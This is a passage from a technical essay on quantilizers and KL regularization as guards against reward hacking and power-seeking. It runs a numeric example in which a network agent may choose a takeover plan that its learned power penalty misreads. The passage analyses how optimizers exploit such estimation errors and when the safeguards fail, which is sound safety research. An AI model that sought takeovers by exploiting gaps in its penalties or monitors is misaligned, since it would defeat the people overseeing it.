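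*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's theorem to estimates that can also err in the safe direction. In the terms used here, suppose P̂ is never more than c too high, and let m be the average underestimate, counting overestimates as negative. The quantilizer's true value is then at least its expected score minus m/q minus c(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.1 the last term is 9c, so if c is one point, the guarantee falls by nine points. A designer can avoid this extra term by counting overestimates as zero when measuring m.

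### The running example

The table shows the procedure applied to the network agent with λ = 1. The ranking by score is C, B, A, D, E. The guaranteed value is the expected score minus m/q, where m = 0.098.

| q | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected score | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 2.99 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 18% | 0.2% | 3.37 | 3.17 | 3.27 |
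| 0.1 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 4.85 | 3.87 | 4.37 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 5.30 | −4.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.00 | −90.00 | −40.00 |

At q = 0.1, the agent gets about 70% of the improvement that a perfect estimate would allow, and it chooses plan C, the takeover, 1% of the time. The true value peaks at 4.51 when q = 0.091. At that point the agent no longer chooses plan A, so lowering q further only shifts probability from plan B, the overhaul, to plan C. Below q = 0.021, the agent does worse than the base policy.

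An agent that always chose B would do better than any of these quantilizers, with a true value of 5. But its density ratio is 11.1, so a designer who did not know where the errors were could guarantee only 3.91. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio has a guarantee of 3.94 and an actual value of 4.5. Taylor's optimality result concerns the guarantee, so another policy can have a higher true value than the quantilizer if the errors happen to lie on actions it does not choose.

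The guarantee column also peaks at q = 0.091, and a designer can calculate it without knowing which plans the estimate misreads. The designer must know m, however, and if a check of a hundred plans missed both C and D, the guarantee would seem to keep rising as q fell. From a hundred measurements with no grave errors, a designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors make up less than about 3% of plans drawn from μ. At q = 0.1, the chance of choosing a misread plan could then be as high as about 30%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 measurements with no grave errors.

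### Best-of-n sampling

Step 1 is impossible when μ can produce too many plans to list. An agent can instead draw n plans from μ, score them, and pick at random among the best k. On average, the n draws contain nμ(x) copies of plan x, and each copy is picked with probability at most 1/k, so the density ratio is at most n/k. Picking among the best 10 of 100 draws comes close to a 0.1-quantilizer and gives a true value of about 4.22 in the running example.

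Best-of-n sampling is the case k = 1: the agent draws n plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Developers often use it with language models, because it needs no further training. Its density ratio is at most n. To find its KL divergence, let u be the share of μ's behaviour that scores lower than a given plan. If no two plans tie, the best of n draws has a density ratio of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that ratio is

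KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

since E[ln u] = −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 10 this is 1.40 nats, compared with ln 10 = 2.30 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Ties make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper limit in general.

In the running example, best-of-10 picks C 1% of the time, B 60% and A 39%, which gives an expected true value of 3.78. It makes C almost ten times as likely as under μ, but B only 6.7 times as likely. The agent therefore takes almost the same risk as the 0.1-quantilizer for a smaller benefit.

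Recent papers propose ways to reduce reward hacking in best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one peak as n grows, and tunes n to that peak. In the running example, the peak is 3.85 at n = 15. The tuning requires samples of the true reward, which for a power penalty would mean careful measurements of P. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-n is open to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses about which the model is uncertain, and does not change the sampling. For a power penalty, this would help only if the model were uncertain about an unfamiliar takeover.

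The test closest to a learned power penalty is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The system sampled candidate actions and chose among them by predicted scores for safety and for the task, much as the agent here combines R and P̂. As the number of candidates grew, it increasingly chose ones with overoptimistic scores. The researchers then fixed the number at 75 and tried soft selection, which spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates. Some settings raised safe task completion 8 to 9 percentage points above the 43.8% achieved without any selection, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No setting was best for both task completion and safety violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

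### Many decisions in a row

An agent that makes T decisions can quantilize each of them separately. Each decision can then multiply the probability of a course of action by up to 1/q, so the density ratio of a whole run can reach (1/q)^T. Suppose a takeover needs three unusual actions in a row and μ takes each with probability 1%, so μ completes the takeover one time in a million. If all three actions have high scores, an agent that 0.1-quantilizes each decision takes each with probability 10% and completes the takeover one time in a thousand. At q = 0.01, it completes the takeover every time. An agent that 0.1-quantilized complete plans would complete it at most one time in 100,000.

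When each decision carries its own separate risk, the expected total cost stays within 1/q times the base policy's total, but that total grows with the number of decisions. In the running example, the 0.1-quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing plan C each time. The chance of choosing it at least once is 63% over a hundred independent decisions and 99% over five hundred. The base policy has a 0.2% chance of choosing C or D each time, which gives an 18% chance of doing so at least once over a hundred decisions. Reducing the risk below that would require a safer base policy, because a quantilizer never chooses the top-scoring plan less often than μ does. MIRI reports that Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

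Quantilizing whole plans keeps the density ratio at 1/q but makes each decision less useful. A ratio of at most 10 means a chi-squared divergence of at most 9, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the agent's expected total score can exceed the base policy's by at most three standard deviations. In the running example, the score has a standard deviation of 2.23 under μ for one decision and 22.3 for the total of a hundred independent decisions. The gain is therefore at most 67 points, or 0.67 per decision, whereas quantilizing each decision separately gains 1.86 per decision. The limit on the gain per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

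Whole plans are also harder to score. The agent has to predict the consequences of many complete runs before it acts, using a model of the environment that is reliable over the whole period. It needs more simulated runs when q is smaller. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory first appeared, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

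A compromise is to divide the allowance among the decisions. To keep the ratio for a hundred decisions at 10, the agent can quantilize each with q = 0.1^(1/100) ≈ 0.977, discarding only the worst 2.3% of μ's behaviour. In the running example, this eliminates plans D and E and raises the true value per decision from 2.89 to 3.14. An agent with this setting can avoid conspicuously bad behaviour but has little room to improve on good behaviour.

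### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments with hand-written proxy rewards, none of which involved a power penalty. People played each game, and Carey ranked the recorded runs by proxy reward, kept the best fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those runs. The reported values of q range from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared these agents with an imitator trained on all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy.

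| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Human runs | Quantilizer compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Minus 1 for each step taken | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a charge for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

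The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three environments. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper, although the paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

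Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, the one environment where the true reward can never exceed the proxy. Yet quantilization worked best in Hopper, where the runs with more forward lean also earned more true reward. A shortage of data may explain some of the difference, since the best 1% of runs is about four games in Video Pinball and 38 runs in Hopper. Carey also warns that a network trained on a sample of runs only approximates the quantilizer, so its performance may fall below the guarantee.

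*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies states where the reward an agent observes differs from the true reward. A takeover with a low estimated penalty is such a state, because its score is high and its true value is low. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It therefore uses a uniform base distribution over states and a reward threshold instead of the fraction q that Taylor's agent uses.

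Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most k of the N states are corrupt, and that for every δ at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold, so the agent picks a sound one with probability at least 1 − k/[(1 − δ)N] and earns at least δ there. The best choice of threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), and the average regret, the true reward lost per step compared with the best possible policy, is at most

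1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing observed reward can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

They also ran an experiment in a gridworld with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles gave 0.9, and the rest gave 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each, and the average for an ideal agent that picks evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

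| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Ideal even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did far better on average, but its results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45). All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so an ideal agent would do equally well at each. With one goal tile, the real agent did much worse than the ideal one, especially at the higher thresholds.

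Everitt and colleagues show that the result depends on what the agent samples from. In one example, a single action leads to an uncorrupted state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks actions at random almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks between the two states with equal probability ends up there half the time. Sampling among high-reward policies can fail for the same reason, since many different policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. To avoid this, they propose choosing policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. The agent would first have to estimate the value of every policy, and a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies, so they call the method impractical.

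### The objection from retargetability

The main theoretical objection to quantilizers as a protection against power-seeking also uses a uniform base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that maximizers are not the only agents that tend to seek power. It defines a decision procedure as retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever the procedure favours the first set, rearranging its goals makes it favour the second.

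The example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: the player dies at once, survives to reach a cherry, or survives to reach an apple. A utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer stays alive in the other four. Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it keeps more outcomes available.

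In an appendix to his thesis, Turner proves a similar result for quantilizers. Let C be the finite set of options, each a probability distribution over outcomes, and let A and B be two subsets of C. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, each obtained by swapping outcomes in a way that leaves C as a whole unchanged, and that the quantilizer's base distribution is uniform over C. Then, for every q and every utility function, the rearrangements of that function that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as many as those that make it more likely to choose from A. Turner proves the same for best-of-k sampling when the k draws come from the uniform distribution.

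In the Pac-Man example, B is the two fruits, A is death, and n is 2. At q = 1/3 the quantilizer behaves like the maximizer, favouring survival in four of the six orders and death in the other two. At q = 2/3 it favours survival in two orders and is evenly split between survival and death in the other four. At q = 1 it samples uniformly, regardless of utility, and survives two-thirds of the time. Weaker optimization does not remove the tendency, because uniform sampling already gives the larger set more probability.

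The theorem counts utility functions and does not give the probability that an agent seeks power under any one of them, so a utility function that gives a 51% chance of power-seeking counts as much as one that makes it certain. The result also covers most rearrangements of a utility function, so it may not hold for the particular one a designer picks by subtracting a power penalty. Most importantly, it assumes a uniform base distribution, and a designer can choose a different one.

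Taylor's guarantee shows how much that assumption matters. If μ gives power-seeking plans a total probability of ε, a quantilizer chooses them with probability at most ε/q, whatever its utility function. If ε < q/2, it chooses them less than half the time under every rearrangement, which reverses the tendency in the theorem. In the running example, the takeovers have a total probability of 0.2% under μ, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses one at most 2% of the time.

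If μ instead gave each of the five plans a probability of 20%, a 0.2-quantilizer would always choose plan C, whose true value is −40. The expected true value would still be negative at higher values of q, at −17.5 for q = 0.4, −10.7 for q = 0.6 and −20.2 for q = 1. Taylor's bound would still hold, but the average underestimate under μ would be 19.6 instead of 0.098.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since a useful system can take on many different goals. A quantilizer is hard to retarget toward power if its base policy rarely seeks power, and for the same reason it is hard to retarget toward any valuable plan that the base policy rarely produces.

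## KL regularization toward a base policy

A quantilizer has to rank the base policy's plans or draw many samples from that policy, while a KL penalty fits into ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty is common in language model training, where *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that one of its purposes is to limit over-optimization of the reward. But the penalty limits an average over all the agent's choices, so one rare plan can still become far more likely.

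### The objective and its optimum

The agent maximizes

J(π) = E_π[S] − β · KL(π‖μ),

where the KL coefficient β is the price, in points of score, of moving one nat away from the base policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Korbak and colleagues (2022) adopted for language models. At β = 0 the base policy drops out of the objective altogether.

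To find the optimum, let Z = Σ μ(x) exp(S(x)/β) and define the policy

π*(x) = μ(x) exp(S(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives S(x) = β ln[π*(x)/μ(x)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) calls π* an exponential tilt of the base policy.

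Plans with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under μ, and each extra β points of score multiplies a plan's probability relative to the others by about 2.7. Since S = R − λP̂, the penalty multiplies a plan's weight by exp(−λP̂/β). If P̂ is zero for a takeover plan, that factor is 1, so KL regularization scales the plan's probability under μ by the same amount as it does for a harmless plan with the same reward and P̂.

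### A fixed coefficient, a target or a budget

A designer can fix β, or can instead set a hard budget k and have the agent maximize its expected score subject to KL ≤ k. The best policy under a budget is also an exponential tilt, with β at whatever value makes the divergence equal to k. If another policy had a higher score with no more divergence, it would also have a higher J, which is impossible. (If the budget is large enough for the agent to choose the top-scoring plan every time, it does that.)

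The two methods differ when the agent finds a plan with a much higher score. In the running example, a coefficient of 4.7 gives a divergence of 0.018 nats, and the agent chooses plan C, the useful takeover, 0.3% of the time. If C's score rose from 8 to 36, an agent with that fixed coefficient would choose C half the time. An agent with a fixed budget of 0.018 nats could choose C at most about 1.2% of the time, however high C's score.

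Ziegler and colleagues used a third method, adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target. They raised β when the measured divergence was too high and lowered it when the divergence was too low. This approximates a budget, though the correction comes only after the policy has moved. It also pushes the agent to use the whole budget, because β falls when the policy stays close to the base policy.

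### The running example

The table shows the optimum for several coefficients, with the 0.1-quantilizer for comparison. Plans D and E have negligible probability in these rows, except that the base policy chooses E, the open seizure of administrator rights, 0.8% of the time.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 2.99 | 2.89 |
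| β = 4.7 | 0.018 | 86% | 13% | 0.3% | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| β = 2 | 0.092 | 78% | 21% | 1.1% | 3.47 | 2.96 |
| β = 1 | 0.67 | 53% | 39% | 8.7% | 4.21 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.742 | 1.89 | 29% | 43% | 27% | 5.24 | −7.90 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.89 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 4.85 | 4.37 |

True value peaks at 3.12, when β ≈ 4.7, and most of the gain comes from avoiding E. Below β ≈ 1.84, the agent does worse than the base policy. The best quantilizer reaches a true value of 4.51.

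The bottom two rows have the same KL divergence, but the KL-regularized agent chooses the takeover 27 times as often. It makes C 274 times likelier than under μ, and plan B, the thorough overhaul, about 5 times likelier. The quantilizer makes both 10 times likelier. KL divergence averages the logarithm of these ratios, and the logarithm of 274 is 5.6, so choosing C 27% of the time contributes only about 1.5 nats. The KL-regularized agent's policy has the highest expected score possible at that divergence, which here requires choosing C often.

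The result is similar when the two methods have about the same takeover rate. At β = 2 the agent chooses C about as often as the quantilizer does, but it chooses B 21% of the time, compared with 90% for the quantilizer. A tilt always raises the probability of a higher-scoring plan by a larger factor, so no coefficient can raise B's probability without raising C's by a larger factor.

Making takeovers rarer under μ has only a limited benefit. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a model in which the base policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε and the learned reward mistakenly scores them γ higher than the good output. In the notation used here, bad outputs become as likely as the good one at β = γ / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. In the running example, C becomes as likely as A (routine upkeep) at a β of about 0.735. If C were a thousand times rarer under μ, this threshold would fall only to 0.365.

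Experts who check a learned reward by labeling outputs from the base model will rarely see the bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore have experts label outputs from a model already optimized against the learned reward, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. They use these labels to correct the reward before the final optimization. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, this reduced reward hacking, while labeling the base model's outputs did not. Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the learned one, which they admit designers typically cannot verify.

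The KL divergence over an agent's run or a long text is a sum over many steps, and a few of them can account for nearly all of it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses language models that earn reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of sampled answers. Changing the reasoning would increase the divergence at many tokens, whereas changing the answer increases it at only a few, so optimization favours changing the answer.

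### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, shows how bad this weakness can get when scores have no upper limit. They treat a learned reward as true utility plus an error. For a penalized agent with λ = 1, these three terms correspond to S, V and the underestimate P − P̂, respectively. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx). Power laws are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

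To prove that heavy-tailed error can be arbitrarily large at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, they construct a policy that raises the probability of the error exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each error above the threshold is larger than t, so the average error rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

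Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion and average 1,500. If the agent raises their frequency to 1%, the average error rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. The agent can add the same 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats by producing errors above a million one time in 100,000. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), raising that chance to c/t adds about c to the average error and requires a divergence of about c nats, however high t is.

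The theorem extends to policies that write text one token at a time. If utility is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the base level, so a heavy-tailed error allows a policy to earn an arbitrarily high score with no gain in utility. In terms of the derivation above, Z is then infinite for every β, and the regularized objective has no maximum.

These results are about which policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues point out that training with a KL penalty might not find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, and that utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a cap or target on the divergence. In their toy model, an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the error, and how severe each exploit is. More severe exploits raise both the reward and the divergence, so the agent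 has to reduce the divergence elsewhere. Once the reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces it less than exploiting the error less often would, so they expect utility to end near its base level.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility provably grows without bound as β approaches zero. For example, if true value and error are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of 2 and 4, tilting raises the average true value by 4/β and the average error by 16/β. Most of the extra score is error, but weaker regularization still always increases the average true value.

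How heavy-tailed the errors are also matters when an agent keeps only plans that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, raising the threshold increases utility without limit, but if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed, utility eventually returns to the base level. Raising the threshold amounts to quantilizing with a smaller q, so quantilizers also lose their benefit under such heavy tails when q is too small, even though Taylor's bound holds at each q.

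Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's text, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from its base model and would raise average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting that sequence would be a poor use of the KL allowance.

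This evidence is only partly reassuring, because light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The larger problem is the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. It would not be enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In their example, utility is a standard normal variable and errors occur only when it lies between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from plans with utility in that ordinary range. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training on learned rewards.

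### From reward errors to penalty errors

These theorems apply to a power penalty with some changes. AUP's penalty is an absolute value, so P̂ is never below zero and S never exceeds R. A low reading can at most remove a plan's penalty. If the task reward has an upper limit, so does the score.

A limit on the score also limits the density ratio. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality with π = μ and f = S/β shows that Z is at least exp(E_μ[S]/β), so no plan's ratio can exceed exp((S_max − E_μ[S])/β), where S_max is the highest possible score. Suppose the designer in the running example knows only that rewards never exceed 10 and that the base policy's average score is 2.99. A coefficient of at least 3.04 then guarantees a ratio of at most 10. At 3.04, the true value is 3.10, compared with 4.37 for the quantilizer with the same guarantee.

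The harm can be large even when the score is limited. If C's true penalty were 5,000 instead of 50, its score would still be 8, so the agent would choose it just as often. At β = 4.7, the agent's policy would then have a true value of −10.7, compared with −2.1 for the base policy.

The result that weaker regularization keeps helping does not carry over, because it assumes that error is independent of true value, and the way the two are defined here makes that assumption fail. The estimated penalty P̂ cannot be negative, so the underestimate P − P̂ is at most the true penalty P. A plan with an underestimate of 50 must have a true penalty of at least 50, so its true value is at most R − 50. Large underestimates therefore go with low true value unless the reward R is very high.

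Task reward may also be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded for its profits, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Clipping the reward would cap it, but the agent would then treat all gains above the cap as equal. If the reward is left uncapped and some of the largest profits come from takeovers that P̂ misses, the agent could still pursue them even under a strict KL penalty.

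### KL terms in current training

Recent papers and lab reports show that many developers have weakened or removed the KL term. Most of these developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The rewards often come from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct.

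Some reasons for dropping the KL term are practical. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, argues that the policy diverges substantially even with a penalty, and that keeping a copy of the base policy to measure the divergence isn't worth the computation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that the two policies did not both fit in the memory of the project's two processors. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing the term as "a common practice" that permits freer updates, and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result.

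Other papers found that the KL penalty lowered performance. *AGPO* (2026) compared coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 and got the best results at 0, where the model solved 77.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark on the first attempt, against 76.3% at 0.001. But performance declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps without the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

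Even where developers keep the KL term, its coefficient may be too small to restrain the policy much. *Euston* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and acknowledges that this leaves the policy substantial freedom. At the optimum of this objective, the odds of a correct answer would be e^1000 times the odds under the base model. Real training stops far short of this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) remarks that policies usually stay close to their starting point without an explicit penalty, because developers rarely train them to convergence.

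KL terms are often kept for reasons that have little to do with exploitation. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains agents to write database queries. Without a penalty, the policy's randomness fell by three-quarters within 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving, so *ReToolSQL* applies a small penalty early and lets it decay. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that, without the penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were likeliest at the start. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed on tasks with rare rewards unless it had a KL penalty, but that penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest data rather than from the base policy.

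Other developers also use an already optimized policy as the reference. The final, agentic stage of *BIRD-RL* (2026) uses the model from the previous training stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with one that minimizes the KL divergence from more than ten specialist models, each already trained with reinforcement learning. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) calculates that repeatedly resetting the reference for m rounds at a fixed coefficient β₀ gives an effective coefficient of β₀/m, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(S/β₀) again. In the running example, one round at β₀ = 5 gives a true value of 3.12, and five rounds give 0.05.

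A KL term in the code may also fail to impose the intended penalty. Shah and colleagues found that common implementations estimate the divergence correctly but miscalculate its gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. One version adds the log ratio of each sampled token directly to the training loss. The gradient of this term averages zero, so on average it doesn't restrain the policy, whatever the coefficient. GRPO uses a different estimator, whose gradient is also biased. For a single choice, Shah and colleagues' formula for that gradient equals the gradient of KL(μ‖π), the divergence with the policies reversed. This reversed penalty mainly penalizes the agent for abandoning what μ does, and only weakly for doing what μ almost never does. At β = 1 in the running example, an agent optimized under it would choose C about 79% of the time, compared with 8.7% under the intended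 penalty. Shah and colleagues recommend adding the log ratio to the reward instead, which gives the correct gradient when training uses fresh samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects GRPO's version by reweighting the samples.

Much of the evidence for dropping the KL term comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward has few errors to exploit. A learned power penalty is more like a learned judge, and KL penalties have worked poorly with learned judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a learned judge and evaluated it with a much larger judge. Reward hacking was similar for KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by penalizing the size of the gradient, which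 also leads to the flatter regions reached by resetting the reference model.

A stronger penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies tasks where the checker accepts both honest solutions and hacks. In one setting, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of hacks. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to the base model's mix of honest solutions and hacks.

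*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty becomes unnecessary once developers have trained the reward model to give low estimates for responses it might otherwise overrate. Some policies far from the base model then perform well without hacking the reward. The equivalent for a power penalty would be an estimator that overestimates power on unfamiliar plans. With that estimator, the agent in the running example could choose B every time.

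## Which base policy to stay close to

A quantilizer multiplies the base policy's expected harm by at most 1/q, so it can only be safe if the base policy is. KL regularization depends on the base policy just as much, because plans with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the base policy μ. If a takeover scores as well as a routine repair, it is less likely than the repair only if it was less likely under μ, and by the same ratio. *GARDO* (2025) uses this property to explain reward hacking in image generators. A uniform base policy, such as the one in Turner's theorem on quantilizers, gives no such protection against takeovers.

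### Four candidates

The table compares four possible base policies for an agent with a learned power penalty.

| Base policy | Accuracy of P̂ on its behaviour | How often it gains power | Useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Good if P̂ was trained on the same records | As often as those people do | Whatever those people can do |
| A model that imitates them | Worse where the model departs from the records | At least occasionally, even if the people never do | About the same, with added mistakes |
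| An earlier version of the agent | Good if P̂ was trained on its logs | Known from the logs, except for rare acts | Whatever it had learned |
| Always doing nothing | Exact under AUP, which sets this penalty to zero | Never | None |

Human demonstrations are a sample of what people do, and they don't give the probability of every possible action. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that a designer who has only demonstrations cannot compute the KL divergence from the agent to the expert, only the reverse divergence from the expert to the agent. The reverse divergence is a poor safeguard because it can stay small when the agent does things no person would do. If an agent copies people 99% of the time and does something no person would do the other 1%, the reverse divergence is only 0.01 nats, while the divergence from the agent to the expert is infinite.

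People also gain power through ordinary work. If a company's administrators take over one another's accounts every week for good reasons, an agent that stays close to their behavior may also take over accounts, but for bad reasons. The designer therefore has to trust the demonstrators to avoid the outcomes the penalty is meant to prevent.

A model trained to imitate people can supply the missing probabilities. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), developers of language models usually choose such a model, fine-tuned on examples of good responses, because it already writes fluently, follows instructions and favours reasonable answers. But small errors of imitation can accumulate. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) recount Ross and Bagnell's result that an imitator with an error rate of ε per action in situations the demonstrator would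 reach can make up to T²ε errors over T steps on its own. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is up to 10 errors, rather than the 0.1 expected if errors did not compound, because each mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) regularizes robots toward an imitation-trained policy and counters this drift with a learned reward that encourages them to return to situations like those in the demonstrations.

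One advantage of using an earlier version of the agent as the base policy is that designers can log its behaviour and train P̂ on the logs. Ackermann and colleagues argue that KL penalties work for learned rewards because a reward model trained on an initial policy's outputs stays accurate near that policy. The advantage disappears if the earlier version was optimized against P̂, because it may already exploit P̂'s errors.

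If the base policy μ always does nothing, an agent with a finite KL budget can't do anything else. Taking another action even one time in a million would give that action an infinite density ratio and the agent an infinite KL divergence from μ. A quantilizer would also do nothing, whatever the value of q. Adding a little noise to the base policy can make the divergence finite, but it can still be very large. Stein's *Well-Posed Regularized Control via (Kalman-)Wasserstein KL Divergences* gives the divergence between two Gaussian policies with standard deviation σ and means 2 apart as 2/σ², which is 2 nats when σ is 1 and 20,000 nats when σ is 0.01.

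A designer could instead make μ a mixture of policies, such as one that does nothing 99% of the time and copies a human administrator the other 1%. The agent can then copy the administrator all the time, and its divergence from μ is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. But the administrator's behavior then determines the relative probabilities of the actions, so the designer again relies on human demonstrations.

Doing nothing is more useful as a fallback. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent whose existing policy works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. At each step the agent either follows that policy or abstains, and it experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. This approach needs no human help, but it does need abstaining to be safe. An agent halfway through replacing a company's backup system might do more damage by stopping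 than by continuing.

Any of the active base policies may also be too far from the behaviour the designer wants. Opryshko and colleagues tested regularization toward a known safe policy, using ten random seeds and two measures of distance. When good behaviour was far from the safe policy, often no single regularization coefficient both prevented reward hacking and let the agent improve.

### The argument against imitators

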